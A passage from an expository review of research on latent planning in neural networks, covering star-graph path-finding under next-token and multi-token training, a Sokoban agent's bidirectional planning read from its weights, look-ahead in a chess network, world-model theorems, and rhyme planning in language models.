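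Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained a model to predict only the first node. It did no better, which suggests that the shortcut harms learning by using up the training signal from the other nodes, rather than by teaching the model something it must unlearn. The small transformer that Xu and colleagues trained did learn a few steps this way, so the depth at which learning fails depends on the set-up.

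Two changes to the training often solved the problem. One was training the model to write the path in reverse, so that finding each node takes a single lookup, as in Maltoni and Ferrara's two-layer model. The other, called teacherless training, keeps the normal order but replaces the answer tokens in the input with identical dummy tokens. The model then can't use earlier nodes in the answer to find the next one, so it has to work out every node from the graph. The table gives the percentage of correct paths for GPT2-Large, a pretrained language model, except in the last row, which counts only the first node.

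| Training | 2 paths of 5 nodes | 2 of 20 | 5 of 5 | 10 of 5 | 20 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Reversed path | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Teacherless | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| First node only | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |

Teacherless training gives the model no easy way to fit the data, and small models trained from scratch almost always failed to learn from it. Where it worked with five paths of five nodes, accuracy rose earlier in training for nodes near the goal than for nodes near the start, which is some evidence that the model learned to work backward one step at a time.

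### Predicting several tokens at once

Huang and colleagues studied a less drastic change, multi-token prediction. Ordinary next-token training minimises

*L*_next = −(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(*xₜ* | *x*₁, …, *xₜ*₋₁),

where *T* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct token *xₜ*. The loss is zero if every probability is 1, and it grows as they fall. Multi-token training minimises

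*L*_multi = −(1/*T*) Σₜ (1/*k*) Σₘ log *pₘ*(*xₜ*₊ₘ | *x*₁, …, *xₜ*),

where *m* runs from 1 to *k*. The network has *k* output heads, small final components that turn the same activations into separate predictions, and head *m* predicts the token *m* places ahead. With *k* = 1, this is next-token prediction. With *k* = 2, the network in the example above has to predict both 6 and 0 when it has read only as far as the start node in the answer.

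After training, Huang and colleagues used only the first head, so every model wrote one token at a time. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy however much training data they had. Models trained to also predict one extra token reached 100% with 0.5 million training examples.

Multi-token training still supplies the correct earlier tokens, but the shortcut is less useful because following one edge isn't enough to predict two nodes ahead. To test whether this was the whole advantage, Huang and colleagues built a control task from binary trees. The tree branches at every intermediate node on the correct path, so knowing the previous node is never enough to choose the next one. Next-token training now improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token training still did better in most settings, especially when data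 or model size was limited. Huang and colleagues warn that a large model with enough data might memorise all the possible trees, so the comparisons with limited data or smaller models are more informative.

They also tried two harder puzzles. In Countdown, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, as in (97 − 40) / (14 − 11) = 19. In their 3-SAT puzzles, it has to set seven variables to true or false so that 45 conditions, each involving three variables, all hold. Accuracy on 3-SAT was 10.40% with next-token training, 28.17% with two predicted tokens, 69.50% with three, 63.10% with four and 87.47% with seven. On Countdown, it rose only from 60.27% to 64.93%.

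These scores show that multi-token training can help with problems that need look-ahead, but not that the models worked backward. Huang and colleagues examined the mechanism only on star graphs, and 3-SAT has no single goal to trace a path back from.

### How an extra target can teach a backward step

To explain the star graph result, Huang and colleagues analysed a transformer with two attention layers, simplified so that they could prove how it learns. In the example above, the model reads ten tokens. The first eight represent the four edges, the ninth is the goal and the tenth is the start.

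| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Token copied in by layer 1 | – | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The trained layer 1 copies the previous token into every position. Position 10 therefore receives the goal, 0, and position 4, where 0 appears as the end of an edge, receives 6. Layer 2 then matches the 0 copied into position 10 with the 0 at position 4 and copies the 6 from there. It learns to ignore the other 0, at position 9. Huang and colleagues call this two-stage reverse reasoning. The model first attends to the goal and then follows an edge back from it, much as a deduction head does in the tree model.

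Multi-token training can find this circuit because it trains the layers separately at first. In the simplified model, the main head reads from layer 2 and has to predict 6, while the extra head reads from layer 1 and has to predict 0. The goal is always at position 9, so the extra head can predict correctly if layer 1 attends one position back. Layer 1's weights depend only on the distance between positions, so it learns to do the same everywhere, including at position 4. Layer 2 then only has to learn to match identical tokens. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling, because the corrections from the extra head reach layer 1 without passing through layer 2, which hasn't learned anything yet.

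Under next-token training, every correction to layer 1 passes through layer 2. At first, layer 2 spreads its attention evenly over all ten positions, so its output is an average of everything layer 1 has copied. The target, 6, is somewhere in the list of edges but never at position 9, where the goal is. Huang and colleagues calculate that increasing the weight for looking one position back lowers the probability of the right answer at a rate of about 0.0008, while increasing the weight for looking further back raises it at a rate of about 0.0004. Training therefore pushes layer 1 away from the pattern the circuit needs.

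The proof covers only two paths of three nodes and one extra predicted token. It trains layer 2 only after layer 1 has finished learning, and it relies on an extra head that reads layer 1 directly, whereas all the heads in a standard transformer read from the top of the network. The argument against next-token training covers only the first adjustments, when all the weights are zero, so it doesn't show where training ends up. Bachmann and Nagarajan had listed three-node paths as a case that next-token training should learn easily, because the answer is the node before the goal. Even the proved circuit can't finish the path, since it finds 6 but then outputs 6 again instead of 0, and the corrections that might fix this error shrink almost to nothing.

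Huang and colleagues also compared standard eight-layer transformers on five paths of five nodes. The next-token model got 97% of its training examples right but only 20% of new ones, and when predicting the hard node it attended mainly to the start. A model trained to predict three tokens got all the training and new examples right, and its layers 3 and 4 attended mainly to the goal. Attention to the goal is consistent with backward chaining, but any successful method has to use the goal. Without a causal intervention like the ones on the tree model, the attention patterns can't show that the larger network traces the path back edge by edge.

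### Other remedies

Changing the training data can work as well as changing the loss. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, inserted subgoals into about half of their training examples. For the path 49, 63, 31, 73, 18, the modified answer might give 31 and 73 between two special markers before continuing to 63. With ordinary training, Llama-3.2-1B, a small pretrained language model, could only guess. With the inserted subgoals, it perfectly solved graphs with two, five and twenty paths of five nodes each, even without writing a subgoal first. On graphs with two paths of ten nodes each, it still guessed when it wrote the path directly, but reached 91% when it first wrote its own subgoal. The modified training thus taught the model latent planning on short paths, but it still needed to write a subgoal for longer ones.

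Ahn, Lamb and Langford (2025), in *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens*, argue that training with separate heads doesn't make the network learn enough about future tokens. Suppose a text begins with three random bits, then a fourth that determines whether the next three repeat the first three or flip each of them. Before the fourth bit appears, each of the last three is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so heads that predict them separately gain nothing from the first three. A model that predicts the last three jointly has to remember the first three, because they leave only two possible outcomes. Ahn and colleagues' method therefore predicts each future token from the network's current activations and the correct tokens in between. It feeds those tokens through a small extra module so that the main network still has to do most of the computation.

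This method solved graphs with two paths of five nodes, two paths of ten nodes and five paths of five nodes, while models with separate heads solved only the smallest. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) similarly reports that a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved graphs with five paths of five nodes, but a model with four separate heads didn't. Huang and colleagues' larger model did solve graphs of that size with separate heads, so the success of multi-token prediction seems to depend on model size and training details.

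Other methods remove the fixed left-to-right order from training. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that a model reliably solved the star graph when it learned to predict tokens from later tokens as well as earlier ones. Hu and colleagues used two encoders, one reading the beginning of a sequence forward and the other reading the end backward. The model uses both encoders' outputs to predict the token after the beginning and the token before the end, so it directly practices finding what precedes the goal. It solved all three graph types they tried, including two paths of twenty nodes.

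Hu and colleagues' model writes an answer using only the forward encoder and a fixed placeholder for the ending. During training, the backward encoder changes what the forward encoder learns. Removing either the backward encoder or the task of predicting the previous token reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

Some of these methods make ordinary prediction slightly worse. On web text, Ahn and colleagues' method, which they hadn't tuned for language, raised the next-token loss of a 162-million-parameter model from 3.062 to between 3.100 and 3.119. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that extra token-prediction tasks, including those of Hu and colleagues and of Ahn and colleagues, consistently worsened next-token prediction in its language experiments.

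### Learning the task from next-token prediction after all

The failure is less general than it first appeared. At the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that standard decoder-only transformers, the type behind most language models, can learn the task after small changes to the training. He first confirmed that ordinary training failed even on graphs of nine nodes with an unlimited supply of new examples. He then made it work on small graphs in several ways:

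- hiding or replacing some of the answer tokens in the input
- naming nodes partway along the path as goals
- mixing paths of different lengths
- training on certain trees and testing on star graphs

Frydenlund argues that these changes work because each gives the network shorter versions of the same backward search. If training hides the first node of a path, the network has to predict the second by tracing back from the goal, which takes one step fewer than finding the first. If the named goal is sometimes two steps from the start, the network can learn that case before longer ones. Two of the changes, varied goals and varied lengths, leave the Clever Hans shortcut available, so blocking it isn't necessary for the network to learn the search.

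This also explains why the tree model could learn what the star graph models couldn't. Its training paths included easy backward problems as well as hard ones, as did the binary trees on which Huang and colleagues' next-token models improved.

Hu and colleagues tried naming intermediate nodes as goals and found it didn't help. When Frydenlund repeated the experiment under conditions close to the original, with a fixed set of examples and many more possible node labels, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. A few failed runs are therefore weak evidence that a model can't learn a task.

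Frydenlund also doubts that choosing a path is what makes the task hard. In one test, models had to write out the first and last node of every path before answering. They learned to identify the two sets of nodes but usually failed to pair each first node with the last node on its path, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Pairing them only requires following a path that never branches, so the model has no choice to make. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing the path, and he cautions against using star graphs to judge planning in general. His own methods all stopped working as the graphs grew, and he leaves open why the shorter problems are necessary.

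Model size matters too. Thankaraj and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B, with ordinary next-token training and no inserted subgoals, solved the task perfectly with two or five paths of five nodes each. With twenty paths, or with two paths of ten nodes, it still did no better than guessing.

### The objective as a cause of backward reasoning

Huang and colleagues changed only the training objective and not how the network writes its output, so their comparison is good evidence that the objective can cause a network to learn a backward method. Other changes may also have this effect, since Frydenlund got models to solve the task mostly by changing the examples. The successful methods all seem to train the network on easier parts of the backward search, whereas ordinary star graph training leaves it with one hard prediction.

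Several large language models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next, are trained with multi-token prediction, but this doesn't establish that they plan backward. DeepSeek-V3 predicts its extra tokens with additional layers that process the earlier text again, and Ahn and colleagues argue that these layers can do work that the main network would otherwise have to learn. In their tests, this form of multi-token prediction also did poorly on star graphs.

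There is even less evidence from ordinary writing. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that next-token training would produce poorly planned stories, because an author must decide on a backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it, but they didn't test this. Thankaraj and colleagues trained a model on simple short stories with future sentences inserted as goals, and had GPT-4 compare its stories with those of an ordinary model. GPT-4 chose their model's stories 76.5% of the time when their model received an explicit goal and the ordinary model received example prompts, but only 40.4% of the time when both models simply continued a story. The training made the model better at reaching a supplied goal, but there was no sign that it planned better stories on its own.

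## A puzzle-playing agent that plans from both ends

The path-finding networks learned from examples that included the correct answer. An agent trained by reinforcement learning gets no such examples and has to find out by trial and error which sequences of actions score well. An agent trained this way to play the puzzle game Sokoban learned to build plans from both ends, forward from the boxes it has to move and backward from the places where they must go.

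### The puzzle and the agent

A Sokoban level is a grid with walls, boxes and target squares, and the player has to push every box onto a target. The levels in this research have a playable area of eight by eight squares, with four boxes and four targets. The player pushes a box by walking into it, but can't pull one or push two at once. A box pushed into a corner is therefore stuck there, so the level is lost if that corner isn't a target. Pushing a box onto the nearest target can also be a mistake, because it earns an immediate reward but may block the only way to another target. An agent that always takes the nearest reward will make such mistakes, so solving levels reliably seems to require looking ahead.

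Sokoban also has obvious starting points for reasoning in either direction. A planner can work forward from a box, considering where pushes could take it, or backward from a target. If the last push is to the right, the box must be on the square just left of the target before the push, and the player must be just left of the box.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC on 900,000 such levels. The training was model-free, meaning nobody gave the network the rules of the game or a search procedure, or trained it to predict how a move would change the board. It received the board as input and earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for each step.

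The network keeps a separate memory for every square of the board and updates it using the memories of the neighbouring squares. The version that most later studies examine has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move, with each run called a tick. The memories carry over from one move to the next, so the network can keep developing a plan while it plays.

After a billion training steps, this network solved 99% of the test levels, compared with 84% for I2A, an agent that simulates possible futures with an explicit model. Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from limited data and do better with more time to think. To test the last of these, they made the agent wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. With the extra computation, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty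 levels. These results are consistent with planning, but a large enough collection of learned habits might produce the same behaviour.

### Reading a plan from the network's memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC agent and examined its activations to find out whether it plans. To count as planning, the agent had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when acting.

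They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, using two concepts:

- the direction from which the agent will next enter the square
- the direction in which the next box to leave the square will be pushed

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign it only after the level ended. A probe that reads the value from the network's memory early in a level is therefore predicting the agent's later behaviour.

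The simplest probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. Because "never" is the right answer for most squares, Bush and colleagues scored the probes by their average F1 score across the five values. In the second layer, the average was about 0.93 for box pushes and 0.86 for the agent's own movements. Baseline probes, which used what was on the square instead of the network's memory of it, averaged about 0.25 and 0.23.

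Because a baseline that uses only one square is easy to beat, they also gave both kinds of probe a three-by-three block. For box pushes, the baseline rose to about 0.52, while the probe of the network's memory rose only to 0.95. The network had evidently already gathered the relevant information from the rest of the board and stored the result at the square being probed.

The researchers also tested whether the network stores a list of its next moves. Probes of a layer's entire memory predicted the agent's action one to ten steps ahead only slightly better than probes of the board did, so the plan is more like directions marked on a map of the board than a list of moves.

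### How the plan grows

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows on the board, most of them formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network built these routes gradually. Some grew forward from a box, one push at a time. Others grew backward from a target, starting with the final push and adding each earlier one until the route reached a box or joined one growing forward from a box. The network often extended several routes in the same tick.

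The network also revised its plans. In one level, the first plan pushed a box into a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. A few ticks later, the plan took the box a longer way round. In other levels, the plan initially sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route during play, the network found another route, but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it sometimes kept to the old one. These revisions are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but the evidence is indirect, since it consists of plans changing for the better.

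The agent's plans improved when it had more time. Bush and colleagues made it stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. After each tick, they decoded the plan and compared it with what the agent later did. The match improved over these ticks, as expected if the network was still working out its plan.

They then designed levels in which the agent needed that time. A box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels without extra time. To solve at least half, it needed one waiting step when the corridor was six squares long, two when it was ten and three when it was fourteen.

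The steady increase suggests a search that covers a limited distance per tick, but it doesn't show the direction, because a search going into the corridor would also take longer when the corridor is longer. Bush and colleagues relied on the decoded plans to determine the direction. In the examples they show, the agent's planned route grows from the far end of the corridor back to the entrance, and the plan for the first box changes once the route reaches the entrance.

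Their evidence for bidirectional search is therefore qualitative, consisting of plans from selected levels, many of them designed to make the plans easy to see. The last push onto a target may be easier to predict than the pushes before it. If so, the arrows could spread from the target as the network becomes more certain, even without any backward inference. Bush and colleagues claim only a strong resemblance to bidirectional search.

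### Steering the agent by changing its plan

The evidence that these plans control the agent's behaviour is causal. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short option, so the researchers edited its memory to favour the long one. Each probe had learned a list of 32 numbers for each value of a concept, and adding that list to the agent's memory for a square should make the network represent that value there. They added the list for "never" to the squares on the short route. At the first square of the long route, they added the list for the direction that would start the agent or the box along it.

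An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the same edits were repeated with random numbers of similar overall size. The table gives the percentage of successes, averaged over five trained or five random probes.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
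| Agent's path, random probes | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rate varied widely across probes, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it. The box result in layer 3 is the most convincing, because random edits hardly ever worked there. The edits also changed the rest of the plan. After an edit at the start of the long route, the decoded arrows usually continued along it.

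A further experiment used 200 levels with a corridor that the agent must not block, none of which it solved without extra time. The researchers edited the agent's representation of the corridor's entrance to encode a plan to step there, as a completed backward search would have done. This edit was highly successful in the second layer, letting the agent solve levels that would otherwise have required waiting steps. A plan that reaches the entrance is therefore enough to change the agent's first move, but the experiment doesn't address how the plan normally gets there.

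Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. They trained new probes on each copy and counted how many more medium-difficulty levels that copy solved when given five waiting steps. Copies with better-formed plans gained more from the extra time. This is a correlation, and many abilities improve together early in training, but it fits the causal results. If the network uses waiting time to extend its plans, it should benefit from that time only once it can represent plans.

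### The mechanism in the weights

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues were studying the same kind of network at the same time. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), they object that Bush and colleagues tested their interventions on simple, handmade levels. They made their own edits at about 24,000 points in standard hard levels. Editing a box's planned direction changed its next move as intended 49% of the time, or 83% if they tried every alternative direction and counted a success when any worked. For the agent's own planned direction, the figures were only 7% and 21%.

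The network therefore seems to plan mainly in terms of boxes and to work out the agent's movements from that. Bush and colleagues suspected this too, because the decoded plans contained far fewer mistakes about boxes than about the agent.

The 2024 study also explains why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses points with every step. The agent apparently learned to do this to gain time for planning. Most of these circles start within the first five steps of a level, and the plan improves faster during them than at comparable moments. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

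However, they doubted that the network searches in the strict sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They found no representation of such a value, though they had low confidence in this conclusion.

A year later, members of the same group read much of the procedure from the network's weights. Each of the network's three layers has a memory of 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that many channels stand for a single direction of movement. When a "box right" channel is active on a square, the agent will push right any box that reaches that square. They classed 59 of the 96 channels as carrying the plan. Erasing what those channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for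 the other 37. Erasing only 37 of the plan channels, chosen at random, still lowered it by 41.3%.

Since the plan sits in individual channels, the weights between them show how the network extends it. The extension works in stages:

1. The first weights detect boxes and targets, and activate a few squares of the plan beside them.
2. Some weights extend a route forward. If "box right" is active on a square, they activate it on the next square to the right, where the box would arrive.
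3. Others extend a route backward. They activate "box right" on the square to the left, from which the box must have come.
4. Weaker weights let a route turn a corner, so the network prefers to continue straight.
5. Walls, targets and boxes contribute negative values, which stop a route from growing past them.

This is much better evidence for bidirectional planning than the drawings of decoded plans. The backward weights carry out a simple form of goal regression by working back from where a box must end up to where it must have been one push earlier. Other channels handle the agent's position by copying the box's route and adding a path for the agent to reach it.

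The network can also back out of a dead end. In one large level, a route growing backward from the target reached a junction and continued straight, because the weights for going straight are stronger. It then turned and ran into a wall. The wall produced a negative value, which spread back along the route and weakened it until the network switched to another branch at the junction. That branch joined the route from the box, and the network solved the level. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall instead of backing out.

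They repeated this edit at similar points across 512 levels. Editing the channels that hold plans for the more distant future prevented the route from being weakened in 85% of cases. Editing the channels for the next ten or so steps did so in only 49%, possibly because negative values serve other purposes there.

When two routes for a box compete, connections between the short-term channels make each direction suppress the others, and the more active one wins. This resembles the choice between plans that the 2024 study did not find, though it compares levels of activity, not the points each plan would earn. In one test, the researchers gave the network two partial routes, each two squares short of the target, and it chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one. The network usually picks short routes only because they tend to connect first.

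Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and extension weights in four more separately trained networks with the same design. They also used their account to fix a failure on boards much larger than those in training, where the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 let the plan extend further, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level that it had failed before. The account is still incomplete; for instance, it doesn't explain what determines when the network leaves one box to work on another.

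The network's design probably helps explain why it learned this method. Every square has its own memory and all squares update together, so the network can extend routes from every box and target without extra computation. If a route grows by one square per tick, working from both ends halves the number of ticks needed. Bush and colleagues point out that Sokoban suits bidirectional search unusually well, because it is obvious where to start at each end. They also report evidence of planning in a network of a different design and, more tentatively, in a simplified version of Pac-Man. But an agent in a less orderly environment may have no clear end states to work back from.

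### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a useful contrast because working back from checkmate is rarely practical. The chess program Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with an explicit forward search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for every legal move. It is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a token. It has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), a follow-up on the same network.

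Jenner and colleagues concentrated on puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves. They found three signs that the network considers them:

- Changing the activations on the square where the player's next-but-one piece move would land, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move.
- Some attention heads appeared to help the network take account of the consequences of future moves.
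- A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

The first result is causal, so the evidence for look-ahead doesn't rest on the probe alone. One attention head also moves information from the square of the later move to the square of the first, which Jenner and colleagues describe as moving it "backward in time". A forward search does the same thing when it examines where a move leads and uses the result to judge the move. Backward chaining, which is easily confused with this, would have to start from a desired outcome, such as checkmate. The evidence shows that the network represents and uses future moves, but not that it searches back from a goal.

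Look-ahead also doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these analyses on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to test whether the look-ahead mechanism fails on them or runs normally and is overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. If so, whether a move is good or bad is only weak evidence of whether the network looked ahead.

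### What a competent agent must know

The Sokoban network learned part of the game's rules although nobody trained it to predict the board. Its extension weights encode where a box goes when pushed. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of tasks must learn something like this.

Their theorem concerns an agent that can see the whole state of its environment and always responds the same way to the same history and goal. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and its rules don't change. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

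Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem states that anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate *P̂* with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose *P* is 0.5 and the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, so δ is also 0.5. If it can handle sequences of 101 subgoals, the error is at most 0.1. With 10,001 subgoals, it is at most 0.01. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

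The proof works by offering the agent choices. In a simplified version, a lever works with an unknown probability. With its first action, the agent must commit to getting either at most 30 successes in 100 pulls or more than 30. If it picks the second option, the lever probably works more than 30% of the time. Repeating the choice with other thresholds shows where the agent switches, which gives an estimate of the probability. An agent that chooses well must have the relevant information in some form, since its choices reveal it.

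The argument depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about these probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only at goals it must reach with its next action. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat, which can control a room's temperature by reacting to the current reading without predicting anything.

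Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Nayebi reports a version of the result for agents that see only part of their environment and do well on average rather than on every goal. Such an agent must remember the past information it needs to predict the results of its actions, though its behaviour may not reveal the environment's hidden rules. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, though the estimate is less accurate for these agents.

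The original theorem doesn't strictly apply to the Sokoban agent, because the agent has a single kind of goal and a box stuck in a corner makes earlier states unreachable. More importantly, the theorem is about the information in an agent's behaviour, not how the agent computes its actions. A table listing a good action for every situation and goal would meet the theorem's conditions without any search.

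An agent with a model can search in either direction. If it knows that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, it can work out where the box will go next or where it must have been before. The Sokoban network has separate weights for each direction, and showing that it uses both required examining those weights.

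## Language models that choose a rhyme before writing the line

The Sokoban network learned a game in which a plan has an obvious beginning and end. Ordinary writing usually has neither, but rhyme gives researchers something similar, because the first line of a couplet roughly determines how the second must end several words before a model gets there. If the model did not account for the rhyme until the last word, there might be no rhyming word that fit the sentence.

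In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out how it arrived at "rabbit", they used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into features. A feature is a pattern of activity that usually stands for one thing, such as a word or a sound. Researchers can suppress or inject a feature while the model runs.

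A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the newline token after the first line, before the model had written any of the second. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the Anthropic researchers suppressed this feature, the model ended the line with other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often, and the earlier words changed as well, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Injecting a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme or fit the context, could make the line end in "green".

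*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that the injections put the chosen word into the line in 70% of 25 poems. In the test that varied the position of the edit, the edit worked only at the newline. The Anthropic researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because the transcoder missed some features or because the model doesn't always plan.

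These are causal results, so they don't depend on a probe. But they come from a single model whose internals outsiders can't inspect, and the evidence that the whole line changes is mostly a few striking examples. Three 2026 studies tested for the same behaviour in open models, with conflicting results about how common it is.

### What "forward" and "backward" planning mean

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a model plans latently if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

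- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write that word at least two tokens later.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write a context that the word fits.

Their example of forward planning without backward planning is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and erasing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning but probably not backward planning, because the model would write "is" whether or not it knew the capital.

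Maar and colleagues use the terms in nearly the same way, but they count any use of the plan in generating the words in between as backward planning. They call backward planning successful if those words make the planned word more likely. A model could meet their looser definition of backward planning by changing its wording in ways that don't help it reach the rhyme.

Neither term means the same as forward or backward chaining. Forward planning means that the model represents a word before writing it, however it arrived at that representation. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have gone from the sound of "grab it" to candidates including "rabbit" and "habit", which is an inference from what it had read and so closer to forward chaining.

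Backward planning has more in common with backward chaining, since the ending determines what must come before it, but a chain of several subgoals has not been shown. In such a chain, a line ending in "rabbit" might need a comparison, the comparison might need something to compare, and that might determine how the line opens. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model built such a chain, finding each node from the one it had just found. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "rabbit" feature promoted features for comparisons such as "like a", which is one step back. To demonstrate a second step, researchers would have to replace the comparison, leave "rabbit" in place, and check whether the words before the comparison changed to fit the new one.

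None of the rhyme studies did this. Their results are equally consistent with a model in which a single goal influences each new word, much as a heuristic guides a forward planner.

### Why decoding a future word isn't enough

Many earlier claims of latent planning rest on probes that predict a model's later words from its current activations. Hanna and Ameisen object that these probes can succeed even when the output requires no planning. If a model always writes the same token, or counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict its output many tokens ahead.

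Their objection applies to *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), which measures the strength of planning by the share of variation in future tokens that activations can predict. When Llama and Qwen generated random samples, this share fell sharply for tokens further ahead. It rose with more samples in the context, to nearly 0.8 for Llama and almost 1 for Qwen. Output that was simply settling into a pattern could produce the same rise.

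Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes to predict words in general text and found that at a distance of eight tokens they did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyming word came eight tokens after the newline on average, yet probes at the newline predicted it much better than that. The models therefore had information about the rhyme at the newline that they don't usually have about words so far ahead. However, Ma and Rui's later experiments suggest that most of the models didn't use this information.

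### Choosing between "a" and "an"

In the simplest case of backward planning, a model plans only one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected answer is "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" rather than "a". They tested five models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

All five models usually wrote "a" when it was correct. When "an" was correct, the two smallest models still always wrote "a", the middle two did better, and only the 14-billion-parameter model was right more than 80% of the time.

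In the larger model, features for "accountant" activated features for saying "an". To test this link, Hanna and Ameisen set a model's planning features to zero where it had chosen correctly and multiplied them by five where it had chosen wrongly. Removing the features made correct uses of "an" less likely, and boosting them made "an" much more likely where a model had missed it. Neither edit had much effect when the right answer was "a", perhaps because a model can produce the more common article by default. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help.

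A feature for "accountant" might also make "an" more likely directly, because the two words often occur together. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits with all the other features frozen, so that only direct effects remained. The effects became much weaker, which suggests that much of the original effect passes through the features for choosing an article.

A second task makes it unlikely that the model simply treats "an accountant" as a single long word. Given the prompt "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model had to choose "is" because the answer was 1. The larger models planned here too, although "is 1" is hardly a fixed phrase. Smaller models could work out the number and still write "there are 1 dog", failing to use the number to choose the verb before it.

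Maar and colleagues found signs of the same ability in much smaller models. They used 20 pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and wrote questions that suggested one noun or the other. Shifting a model's activations at the end of the question towards the other noun changed both the answer and the article before it. The shares of "a" and "an" moved in the expected direction in all 23 models, the smallest of which had a billion parameters.

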